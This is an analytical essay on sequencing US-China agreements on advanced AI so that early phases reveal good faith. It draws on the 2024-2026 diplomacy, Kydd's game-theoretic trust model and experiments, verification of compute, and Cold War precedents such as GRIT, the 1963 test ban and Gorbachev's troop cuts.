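# Sequencing international AI agreements so that early phases test good faith

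## What a phased agreement is, and what the United States and China have agreed on AI

A phased agreement is one whose obligations take effect in stages, with each stage depending on how the previous one went. Diplomats have used this design for nuclear deals, ceasefires and trade settlements, mostly between parties with good reason to doubt each other. Some people now propose it for limits on advanced AI. The governments of the United States and China matter most to such limits because their countries' companies build nearly all frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time).

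The American and Chinese governments might each be willing to limit how much computing power a company may use to train one model, if the other did the same, because both would prefer that to a race. But American officials might worry that an undeclared data centre in western China would train past the limit while American companies kept to it, and Chinese officials might have the same worry about a data centre in Texas. Both governments would then refuse the limit, even though neither meant to cheat, because neither could verify the other's intentions.

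Each government has suspected that calls for restraint on AI were a ploy to favour the other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 President Donald Trump at first dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to hand China an advantage. It also reports that the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called similar warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, "fearmongering" meant to hand the advantage to the United States.

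### The basic terms

Good faith here means a state's willingness to keep more demanding commitments later. A state acts in bad faith if it complies early in order to gain from cheating later. A cooperative state prefers mutual restraint to cheating a partner who complies, while an exploitative state prefers to cheat. Trust is the probability one state assigns to the other being cooperative, so two presidents can be friendly at a summit even if each sees only a one-in-five chance that the other's state is cooperative.

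An example with invented numbers shows why the decision to sign depends on trust. Suppose that, compared with racing, each side gains 4 from mutual restraint and loses 12 if it holds back while the other cheats. Suppose also that a cooperative partner complies and an exploitative one cheats. A state with trust *t* then expects 4*t* − 12(1 − *t*) from signing, which is positive only if *t* is above 0.75. At a trust of 0.6, the expected result is −2.4, so the state refuses even if its partner is in fact cooperative.

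The agreement can be divided into a first phase and a main phase. The first-phase stake is what the parties can win or lose in the first phase, as a fraction of what is at stake in the main phase. With a first-phase stake of one tenth, early restraint is worth 0.4 and a party that is cheated loses 1.2. The condition for moving on is the written test that the parties must meet before the next phase begins.

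### Three purposes that people run together

One reason to divide an agreement into phases is to limit losses. A state that meets a cheat in the first phase loses 1.2 instead of 12, and can then stop. But at a trust of 0.6, the first phase by itself still has an expected value of −0.24, because making it smaller reduces the expected loss but does not turn it into a gain.

A different reason is to build working habits. Officials learn whom to call, what the other side means by a word like "incident", and how long a reply normally takes. Much of this comes from confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, meant to reduce misunderstanding without restricting forces or capabilities. These habits are useful whatever the parties intend. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a war, but it is weak evidence of good faith because it can work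 even between two governments that both plan to cheat.

A small first phase can also help a state learn the other side's intentions. Suppose an exploitative state always cheated at the first opportunity. A state with trust of 0.6 could then enter the small phase and go on to the main phase only if its partner had complied. It would have a 60% chance of gaining 0.4 and then 4, and a 40% chance of losing 1.2 and leaving. The expected value is now 2.16, so the state would sign instead of refusing. This gain depends entirely on the assumption that an exploitative state cheats immediately. If it expects a larger prize later, it has every reason to comply while the stakes are low. Early compliance is informative only when it is a costly signal, an act that reveals intentions because an exploitative state would lose too much by imitating it.

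Learning also depends on seeing what the other side did. Verification means checking, by inspection, sensors, records or intelligence, that a party does what it declared or promised. Some parts of AI are easier to verify than others. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models (or the number of operations they perform), is partly visible because large data centres are hard to hide and draw a lot of power. Anyone can run and test an open-weight model, since its developer has published the trained parameters. A model that stays inside a company is much harder for a foreign government to examine.

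Steps can be reciprocal or parallel. A state takes reciprocal steps on condition that the other side acts too, and parallel steps for its own reasons, regardless of what the other side does. Which kind suits AI is disputed.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had promised in California six months earlier. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

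Biden and Xi agreed on one substantive point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Both governments included this principle in their summaries of the meeting, but the leaders did not attach any procedure to it.

Under Trump, the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only "uncertain promise" in the channels announced at the summit. The former American officials in Chow's article were more favourable, because talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason to talk, but a government could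 learn a great deal about a rival's capabilities without becoming any surer of its intentions.

The new talks began inside the trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during an eighth round of consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents at pre-summit meetings. These were apparently the same meetings. Holding the AI talks within trade negotiations makes it harder to judge intentions from conduct. If a tariff dispute stops the consultations, the AI talks may stop too, and the interruption would be weak evidence of either side's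 good or bad faith on AI.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed, and at its end each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The two texts, both of which ChinaTechNews quotes, match closely. There is to be a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. They differ in small ways:

- The White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue. The Chinese State Council wrote that they agreed on its establishment.
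- The White House put the next exchange "by November 2026", the State Council "in November 2026". A meeting in October would satisfy the American wording and miss the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also has the next round taking place in November.
- The White House text is about "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text is about AI.

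The last difference is trivial as policy, but it shows how the two governments' accounts can differ on whether a promise was made at all. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's text, published a day later, did not use the phrase. Whether a promise exists has to be settled before anyone can judge who is keeping it.

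Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu found no major breakthrough in the summit, but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", which is habit-building in the terms above. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

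### Shenzhen and the missing dialogue

The leaders met again on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said the meeting would "advance" the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel seems to have been unfinished, because Bessent said in the same speech that the two countries were still establishing it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

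On Monday 16 November, the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry. These details come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip curbs would be one of the tests of the détente.

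By the definition above, the curbs did not show bad faith. Neither government's September wording on AI contains a promise about chips, and a cooperative state may compete as hard as it likes where it has made no promise. But a Chinese official trying to predict how Washington would behave under a future agreement will probably take the curbs into account, because states judge each other by everything they see, and conduct in a first phase is only part of that.

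Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at the meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The main AI result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the 2024 Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, though it's hard to tell how far. In the remarks quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the broadest version but might well comply with the narrowest. This is also one official's account in a television interview, whereas both governments included the Lima sentence in their written summaries.

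Neither government seems to have publicly confirmed that the dialogue due in November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, gave no date and suggested asking the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The Reuters account of Shenzhen from 21 November mentions no session. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may regard the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, which would be consistent with Bessent's talk of "advancing" the dialogue.

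Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of 2026. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said as early as July that Washington was treating the whole summit as a backdrop for that meeting. AsiaOne expects the two leaders to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, and lists no AI item.

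### Which commitments anyone could check

A commitment can be checked if the parties can say what would count as a breach and the other government has some way to detect one. Most US-China commitments on AI since 2024 fail at least one of these conditions.

| Commitment | What a breach would be | Could the other government tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Handing the decision to a machine | Hardly: command arrangements are among the best-kept secrets a state has |
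| A further AI exchange by, or in, November 2026 | No meeting | Yes, though outsiders depend on an announcement |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | No working channel, but with no published deadline | Yes for its existence; no for its use, without a public definition of an incident |
| A memorandum on military crisis communications (September 2026) | No signature | Yes |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | None: Bessent voiced an expectation | Nothing to check |
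| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Unclear, because the scope shifts | Rarely, and perhaps only after an attack |

So three items contain something that can be checked: holding a meeting, opening a channel and signing a memorandum. The channel might eventually become a real test of good faith, for instance if one government kept quiet about an incident that the other had already detected, but the two governments would first have to agree that they must report such incidents.

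The three items also do not yet amount to a phased agreement. The September wording on AI includes no later stage and no condition for moving on, so neither success nor failure has an agreed consequence. A government that meant to break a serious limit on AI in 2028 could send a delegation, install a telephone line and sign the memorandum with almost no effect on its plans.

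## Setting the stakes: why a first step can be too cheap to reveal anything

A first phase can expose a state that plans to cheat later only if it puts enough at risk that the state would rather cheat straight away. The usual starting point for working out how much is enough is a small game in political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which he developed further in a 2005 book. In his game the stake can be too low or too high, and the useful range depends on how much the two sides trust each other at the start.

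### Kydd's two-round game

Two states play a two-round game, each choosing in both rounds whether to comply or cheat. Each knows whether it is itself cooperative or exploitative, but can judge the other only by its trust in it, *t*. They choose simultaneously in the first round, then each sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again. The second round represents the main phase of an agreement, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by *a*, the first-phase stake.

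The payoffs below are the ones that Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use to illustrate the main phase.

| What happens | A cooperative state gets | An exploitative state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats and the other complies | 1 | 2 |
| It complies and the other cheats | −1 | −1 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of state lose the same amount when a partner cheats, so they have the same reason to fear cheating. They differ only in what they want from a partner that complies.

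If there were only the main phase, a cooperative state would gain 1 by complying instead of cheating when its partner complied, and lose 1 when its partner cheated. It would therefore comply only if its trust was at least one half. (The invented numbers in the previous section gave a threshold of 0.75, because they made the loss three times the gain.)

Adding the first round produces four possible outcomes:

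- Trust is at least one half and the first-phase stake is small. Everyone complies early, because cooperative states are willing to enter the main phase anyway and exploitative states want to get there too. Nobody learns anything, and the exploitative states cheat in the main phase.
- Trust is below one half and the stake is large. Nobody dares start, so two cooperative states cheat each other in both rounds.
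- Trust is below one half and the stake is small. Cooperative states comply, and exploitative states imitate them some of the time.
- The stake is large enough to put off exploitative states but not cooperative ones. Only cooperative states comply, and one round is enough to tell the two kinds apart.

When trust is low and the early stake is small, exploitative states cannot all imitate cooperative ones. If they did, early compliance would leave trust at its starting level, below one half, so no cooperative state would comply in the main phase and the imitators would gain nothing. If trust starts at 0.2, early compliance can raise it to one half only if exploitative states imitate at most a quarter of the time.

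If each state expects the other to cheat in both rounds whatever happens, its best reply is to do the same. This holds at any level of trust and any stake. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this outcome aside, arguing that states which trust each other enough would not settle on mutual cheating when something better was available. That seems reasonable for a model, but it means that a well-chosen stake makes reassurance possible without guaranteeing it.

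### Deriving the range of useful stakes

Suppose everyone expects cooperative states to comply in the first round and uncooperative states to cheat, and that if a state does cheat then, others will cheat against it in the main phase. Would either kind of state want to behave differently from what is expected?

An exploitative state could imitate a cooperative one by complying. Complying gives it *a* instead of 2*a* if its partner is cooperative, and −*a* instead of 0 if its partner is exploitative, so imitation lowers its payoff by *a* either way. With probability *t*, the partner is cooperative, mistakes the imitator for another cooperative state and complies in the main phase, where the imitator can cheat for a payoff of 2. Imitation therefore adds 2*t* to its expected payoff in the main phase, and an exploitative state will refuse to imitate if *a* is at least 2*t*.

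A cooperative state could refuse to take the risk. Complying instead of cheating gains it *a* if the partner is cooperative and loses it *a* if the partner is exploitative, so its expected loss is (1 − *t*)*a* − *ta*, or *a*(1 − 2*t*). Complying also gives it a probability *t* of reaching mutual compliance in the main phase, which is worth 2. So it will comply if *a*(1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*.

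With trust below one half, the first round separates the two kinds of state when

2*t* ≤ *a* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Trust | Smallest stake that exploitative states refuse to imitate | Largest stake that cooperative states accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

With these payoffs the range is never empty, because a cooperative state loses less in the first round than an imitator does. Kydd concluded from this that states wanting only security can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", a strong claim that Yoder and Haynes quote from his book.

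But as trust falls, the range of workable stakes shifts and becomes very narrow. A stake of 0.5 works when trust is 0.2, but even a cooperative state would refuse it when trust is 0.1. A lower stake of 0.22 works at 0.1, but exploitative states would often imitate cooperative ones if trust were 0.2. No single stake works at both levels, and nobody can measure one government's trust in another to within 0.1.

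The smallest useful stake rises with trust because *t* is also an exploitative state's chance of meeting a partner it can fool. The more likely its partner is to be cooperative, the more the exploitative state will sacrifice to look cooperative too.

The two sides may also start with different levels of trust. If Washington's trust in Beijing were 0.2 and Beijing's trust in Washington were 0.1, the American stake would have to lie between 0.40 and 0.67 and the Chinese stake between 0.20 and 0.25. These ranges don't overlap, so equal steps could not separate the two kinds on both sides. Yoder and Haynes report that unequal trust leaves Kydd's general results intact. Still, negotiators would have to ask more of the more trusting government, which could be hard to defend at home.

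### What a hotline or a voluntary report is worth

Suppose the main phase is a limit on training compute, and a hotline for AI incidents puts one hundredth as much at stake. This figure is invented and probably too high. At a trust of 0.2, an exploitative state would give up 0.01 by honouring the hotline and get an expected 0.4 in return, forty times as much. It would therefore honour the hotline, so an answered call is no evidence of good faith.

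A stake of 0.01 would separate the two kinds of state only if trust were about 0.005. Each government would then be almost certain that the other was exploitative, and it is hard to see why they would be negotiating a limit on compute.

The same arithmetic applies to a voluntary incident report, perhaps with more force, since the reporting government chooses which incidents to disclose. The receiver also often cannot tell which issue motivated a cooperative act, a problem that *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) discusses in general terms. A government might report accidents because it fears them, while remaining fully committed to winning a military lead in AI. Its report would be sincere but would be little evidence of whether it would keep to a compute limit.

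Making the first step more expensive would fix this only if the expense fell more heavily on exploitative states. Suppose each government must pay a non-refundable sum *s* towards a joint safety institute before the main phase. Cooperative and exploitative states both expect to gain 2*t* from being believed, so any sum that one would pay, the other would pay too.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more skeptical of sunk costs, which are costs a state bears whatever it does later. They ask how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state would gain even more from calming its rivals than a restrained one would, because doing so would preserve its chance to dominate them later. They are more hopeful about costs that a state recovers if it keeps its word, such as assets held in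 escrow, but warn that the assets might be small compared with the gains from breaking it.

Easy first steps may still carry some information. Patell and Guest describe private assurances as "cheap talk", or statements that a government gives up nothing to make, but they think sustained diplomacy gives noisy evidence about a government's priorities. Yoder notes that in models of reassurance the greediest states often pursue their aims immediately instead of pretending. An easy first phase might therefore expose a state that is too greedy to wait, but it won't expose a patient cheat, which is the greater worry for a long agreement on AI.

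### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's game in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They repeated the game 24 to 43 times, with random pairings, in each of 18 sessions and collected 8,046 observations.

At the start of each game, the software assigned each player a cooperative or exploitative type. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was cooperative, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-phase stake was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. In the main phase, a cooperative player earned $1 if both complied, 67 cents for cheating a partner who complied, 33 cents if both cheated, and nothing for complying when the partner cheated. An exploitative player earned 67 cents if both complied and $1 for cheating a partner who complied, with the other payoffs unchanged. These amounts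 have the same spacing as the payoffs above, so the same bounds apply.

After the first round, players saw what their partner had done. Before the main phase, they guessed the partner's kind, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and stated how confident they were.

The results went in the direction Kydd's model predicts:

- Pairs of cooperative players reached mutual compliance in the main phase most often when the first-phase stake was intermediate.
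- Raising the stake made both kinds less willing to comply in the first round, but exploitative players dropped out faster. Their compliance fell sharply between stakes of 0.2 and 0.4, while cooperative players' compliance stayed roughly level up to 0.6.
- At a stake of 0.2, cooperative players accounted for less than 60% of first-round compliance. At a stake of 2 they accounted for nearly 85%.
- Players' trust in a partner who had complied rose more when the stake was higher.

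The third result is probably the most useful for AI agreements. With odds of one third, one half and two thirds, about half of all players were cooperative. So seeing a partner comply at a stake of 0.2, which is twenty times the stake I assumed for a hotline, would have justified raising trust from about 50% to somewhere under 60%.

However, the effects were much smaller than predicted. Kydd's model implies that cooperative pairs should always have complied in the main phase under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stake. Across all levels of trust, their highest compliance rate was just over 40%, at a stake of 0.6. Even with two-to-one odds that a partner was cooperative, the highest rate was 54%.

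Low trust also reduced cooperation more than Kydd's conclusion would suggest. When the odds of a cooperative partner were one third, cooperative pairs failed to reach mutual compliance 60 to 80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1. By the formula above, stakes of 0.8 and 1 should have separated the two kinds completely. Yoder and Haynes reject Kydd's claim that initial trust hardly matters, but they do not think this result refutes his logic, because his own model has a narrower useful range at lower trust.

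Much of the shortfall seems to have come from excessive pessimism. Cooperative players cheated in the first round 43.4% of the time in conditions where complying would have been the better choice. With high trust and a stake of 0.6, for example, complying in the first round had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for cheating. Yoder and Haynes also found that, after seeing a partner comply, cooperative players who had complied raised their trust by 0.254 on average, while those who had cheated raised it by 0.189. The cooperative players who cheated guessed their partner's kind correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who complied.

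It is uncertain how much of this carries over to governments. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials may be more rational than students, in which case signals would work better than they did in the laboratory. But the players also had advantages that governments lack: they knew the exact stake and odds, and they saw their partner's move without error. I trust the direction of the results more than their size.

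### What verification changes

Governments need verification to get anything like the clear view that the laboratory players had. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) distinguishes verification from commitment on the grounds that verification doesn't change the game's payoffs. That's true if each phase is a single instant. But if a phase lasts for months, a government that detects cheating early can stop complying early, which reduces both its own loss and the cheater's gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that verification of AI lowers the expected value of defecting by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

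Negotiators who add inspectors to a first phase and change nothing else may make it less informative. At a trust of 0.2, for example, the useful stakes run from 0.40 to 0.67. If verification halves the first-phase loss from complying when the other side cheats, the range moves to between 0.67 and 2.0. Cooperative states will then accept much larger first steps, but imitating them also becomes safer, so a stake of 0.5 no longer separates the two kinds of state.

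Verification in the main phase has more straightforward benefits. If it cuts the prize for cheating there from 2 to 1.5, the smallest useful first-phase stake falls from 0.40 to 0.30, because an exploitative state gains less by imitating a cooperative one. If it cuts the main-phase loss from complying while the partner cheats to a quarter, a cooperative state with a trust of 0.2 can enter the main phase without a first phase. If it pushes the prize for cheating below 1, even an exploitative state would rather comply when its partner complies.

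In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out this last possibility for a pause in frontier AI development. Both governments in Gan's game are exploitative in the sense used here: each would get 3.2 from an unanswered secret advance and only 2.5 from a mutual pause. If one government detects the other's advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0, the same as each government gets in an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

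So an agreement can hold without good faith or near-certain detection. But a detection rate of 32% deters only a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes. A government that cheated anyway would go undetected about 68% of the time.

The time available for detection also shrinks. Computing capacity keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. In the main example, a follower that begins six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it starts two years in. The monitoring needed to deter cheating roughly doubles, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the governments would pay. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months even if it started cheating at the beginning.

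The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. But the direction matters for sequencing, because inspectors who can detect cheating in time during the first phase may be too slow by the main phase.

Verification carries risks as well as financial costs. *The Manhattan Trap* discusses Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control often fails because the openness needed to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. The paper suggests that AI agreements could avoid this problem, for example if states kept large training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI.

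Strong enforcement can also make it harder to learn about intentions. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away With Lawyers* describes an experiment in which people decided whether to entrust money to a partner, who could share it or keep most of it. Some were told that the partner had chosen a binding contract and then, after two rounds, had rejected it. Among them, the share who chose to trust fell from 100% to about 40%. Part of the drop may reflect the rejection itself, which is a bad sign. But two rounds of good behaviour under contract had not built enough trust for most people to keep trusting the partner without one.

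### Where the model's assumptions give way

Real agreements can have many phases. Suppose trust is 0.2 and negotiators add a hotline worth 0.01 before a first phase worth 0.5. Exploitative states would honour the hotline to reach the more valuable phases, so trust would stay at 0.2. The 0.5 phase would then separate them from good-faith states just as it would have without the hotline, so the hotline would neither help nor harm the test.

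Longer relationships change why states comply. A companion paper, Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000), models how small cooperative gestures build trust among many players. In a related version, players who are not altruistic can come to trust each other if they keep meeting. A state may then comply because it values future dealings, and that motive is enough as long as it expects those dealings to continue.

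*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) also finds an intermediate range outside the two-round game, in a model of costly reassurance between overlapping generations of players. When the cost of reassurance is in that range, normal players sometimes send it after an alarming private signal, and bad players imitate them. Even a small chance that the exchange leaks can then lead to lasting peace or lasting conflict between the two sides.

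Kydd also treats each state as a single actor. This fits AI badly, because a government may sincerely accept a limit that one of its companies then breaks. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments may not distinguish between the company and the state. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated Google DeepMind's success with its Go-playing system AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. A company's breach could therefore destroy trust in a government that was cooperating. Good behaviour by a company, meanwhile, may reveal little about what its government wants.

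A state's intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. New leaders may take over, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once overwhelming power is within reach. Even a perfectly chosen first phase in 2027 would only reveal a state's intentions in 2027. This is a reason to keep the gap between phases short, and perhaps to repeat a step that requires real sacrifice after a change of government.

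A state's behaviour can also change when power shifts, even if its intentions stay the same. Yoder argues that a rising state may cooperate now because others constrain it, and stop when they no longer can. In that case, its early behaviour is a poor guide to its later behaviour. Patell and Guest think powerful AI could make this problem severe, because the gains from exploiting a decisive lead might far exceed any sacrifice a state had made earlier.

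Suppose the prize for cheating in the main phase is *v* instead of 2, and the other payoffs used above stay the same. An exploitative state will imitate unless the first-phase stake is at least *vt*, while a cooperative state will refuse any stake above 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). At a trust of 0.2, the two bounds cross when *v* reaches 3.33. If the prize is 10, exploitative states will imitate at any stake below 2.0, but cooperative states won't go above 0.67, so no first phase can separate them. This violates the condition in Kydd's 2000 article that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

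Nobody knows what *v* is for advanced AI. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show that such uncertainty can prevent cooperation even between states with no wish to exploit each other. In their model, each government makes a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the advantage of striking first. Both do best to cheat if the advantage is large enough, but if it is smaller, each would rather comply as long as the other does.

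A government cheats if its estimate is on the dangerous side of the line. One whose estimate is just on the safe side cheats too, because its rival's estimate may be on the dangerous side. A government with a slightly more reassuring estimate has to worry that its rival is in that second position, and the same reasoning extends to every more reassuring estimate. In the only equilibrium, both governments always cheat, even when each is certain that both would prefer mutual compliance. Acharya and Ramsay also find that talking beforehand often fails to help.

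Their result requires cheating to be fairly safe compared with complying. It also covers only talk that involves no sacrifice, as Yoder and Haynes point out, so it does not rule out reassurance through a first phase that demands one. But it suggests that uncertainty about the technology can do as much damage as uncertainty about intentions. A test result might stop the chain of worry if both governments had seen it and each knew the other had, whereas two accurate intelligence estimates, each held in secret, would not.

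## Whether to trade steps or act in parallel

Two governments that agree on the size of a first step must still decide who takes it. They could act at the same time, as the states in Kydd's game do, or one could go first and wait for the other. Either government could also make its step conditional on a response, or take it regardless.

In a single step with the payoffs used for Kydd's game, a cooperative government needs a trust of at least one half to comply when both governments act at once. If it goes first and its rival can see what it does, a trust of one third is enough. A cooperative rival will copy whatever it sees, so complying earns 2 from a cooperative rival and loses 1 to an exploitative one, while holding back earns nothing from either.

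A rival that sees the first step and does nothing also loses its best excuse, that it was afraid of being cheated. A matching response is weaker evidence of good faith, because an exploitative government that has just watched its rival comply may be almost certain it can cheat that rival in the main phase, which gives it more reason to match the first step. All of this assumes that the first mover cannot quietly reverse its step while the other side is responding.

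### Osgood's plan

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States take the first step in a plan he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

Osgood wanted Washington to announce each step in advance and invite the Soviet Union to respond in whatever way it chose. Washington would then carry out the step on schedule, even if Moscow had promised nothing, so that nobody could mistake it for a bargaining trick. Washington would take larger risks only if Moscow responded, and would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. The steps would also be spread across different fields, so that a run of concessions did not weaken the United States in any one of them.

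The early steps in GRIT are unconditional, and the later ones depend on what the rival does. This limits the initiator's losses, but a rival that plans to cheat later can reciprocate while the concessions are small and stop when they become large.

### Kennedy's pause in 1963

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that talks on a test ban would open in Moscow. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center, and believed that mistrust was distorting how each side saw the other's proposals.

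The pause in atmospheric nuclear testing required little sacrifice because both countries had finished large rounds of tests at the end of 1962. The United States could have resumed testing if the Soviet Union did. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its borders, because the explosions spread radioactive debris.

Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America, the American state broadcaster. Ten days after the speech the two governments signed an agreement to set up a hotline, though Moscow had already accepted the idea in April. On 5 August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet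 Union.

It's hard to say how much of this the pause caused. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he points out that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators had achieved nothing substantive before the crisis and signed two agreements within nine months of it. He adds that Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. The crisis probably explains why Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, both wanted an agreement. The pause may have helped Khrushchev believe that Kennedy wanted one.

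In the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to what each could check for itself, and both went on testing underground. Their compliance showed little about whether either would keep a promise to limit its arsenal.

### Gorbachev's moratorium and his troop cuts

In August 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, tried a similar step by stopping all Soviet nuclear tests and inviting the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan's administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just completed a heavy round of testing, that nobody could reliably verify a ban on underground tests, and that the United States needed to test its own weapons. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the United States carried out more than twenty tests before he ended it in February 1987.

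Gorbachev asked Washington to halt a programme it valued, whereas Kennedy had asked Moscow to refrain from something it was not then doing. Washington's refusal was therefore poor evidence of American intentions, because a cooperative government that thought tests essential to its deterrent would also have refused. Washington learned little about Moscow either, since a Soviet government that meant to cheat on later agreements could also have accepted a pause after a busy round of tests. In 1986 the Soviet authorities made a less famous but probably more informative decision when they let American scientists install seismometers near their main test site in Kazakhstan, a real break with Soviet secrecy.

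Gorbachev's announcement at the United Nations on 7 December 1988 was much harder to dismiss. He said the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 soldiers within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault troops and river-crossing equipment that an army would need to attack westward.

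A state planning to invade Western Europe would have lost far more from the Soviet cuts than one that only wanted to defend itself, so the cuts were evidence that the Soviet Union was not planning an invasion. NATO members could count the tanks as they left. The Soviet Union also needed to save money, so goodwill may not have been the main motive, but the cuts made a surprise attack harder either way.

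Even so, the American response was slow. George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, spent months reviewing policy, and proposed cuts to American troops in Europe only at the end of May. Moscow learned that it could wait almost six months for an answer even to a large and visible concession. Under a phased AI agreement that gave the other side thirty days to reciprocate, a delay like Bush's would count as a refusal.

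### Starting at home

American officials had begun to change their minds about Gorbachev before the troop cuts. In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026), Penn State political scientist Roseanne McManus and her co-authors trace much of that change to his domestic reforms. The article appeared in the *American Political Science Review*, and Penn State summarises it in *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*.

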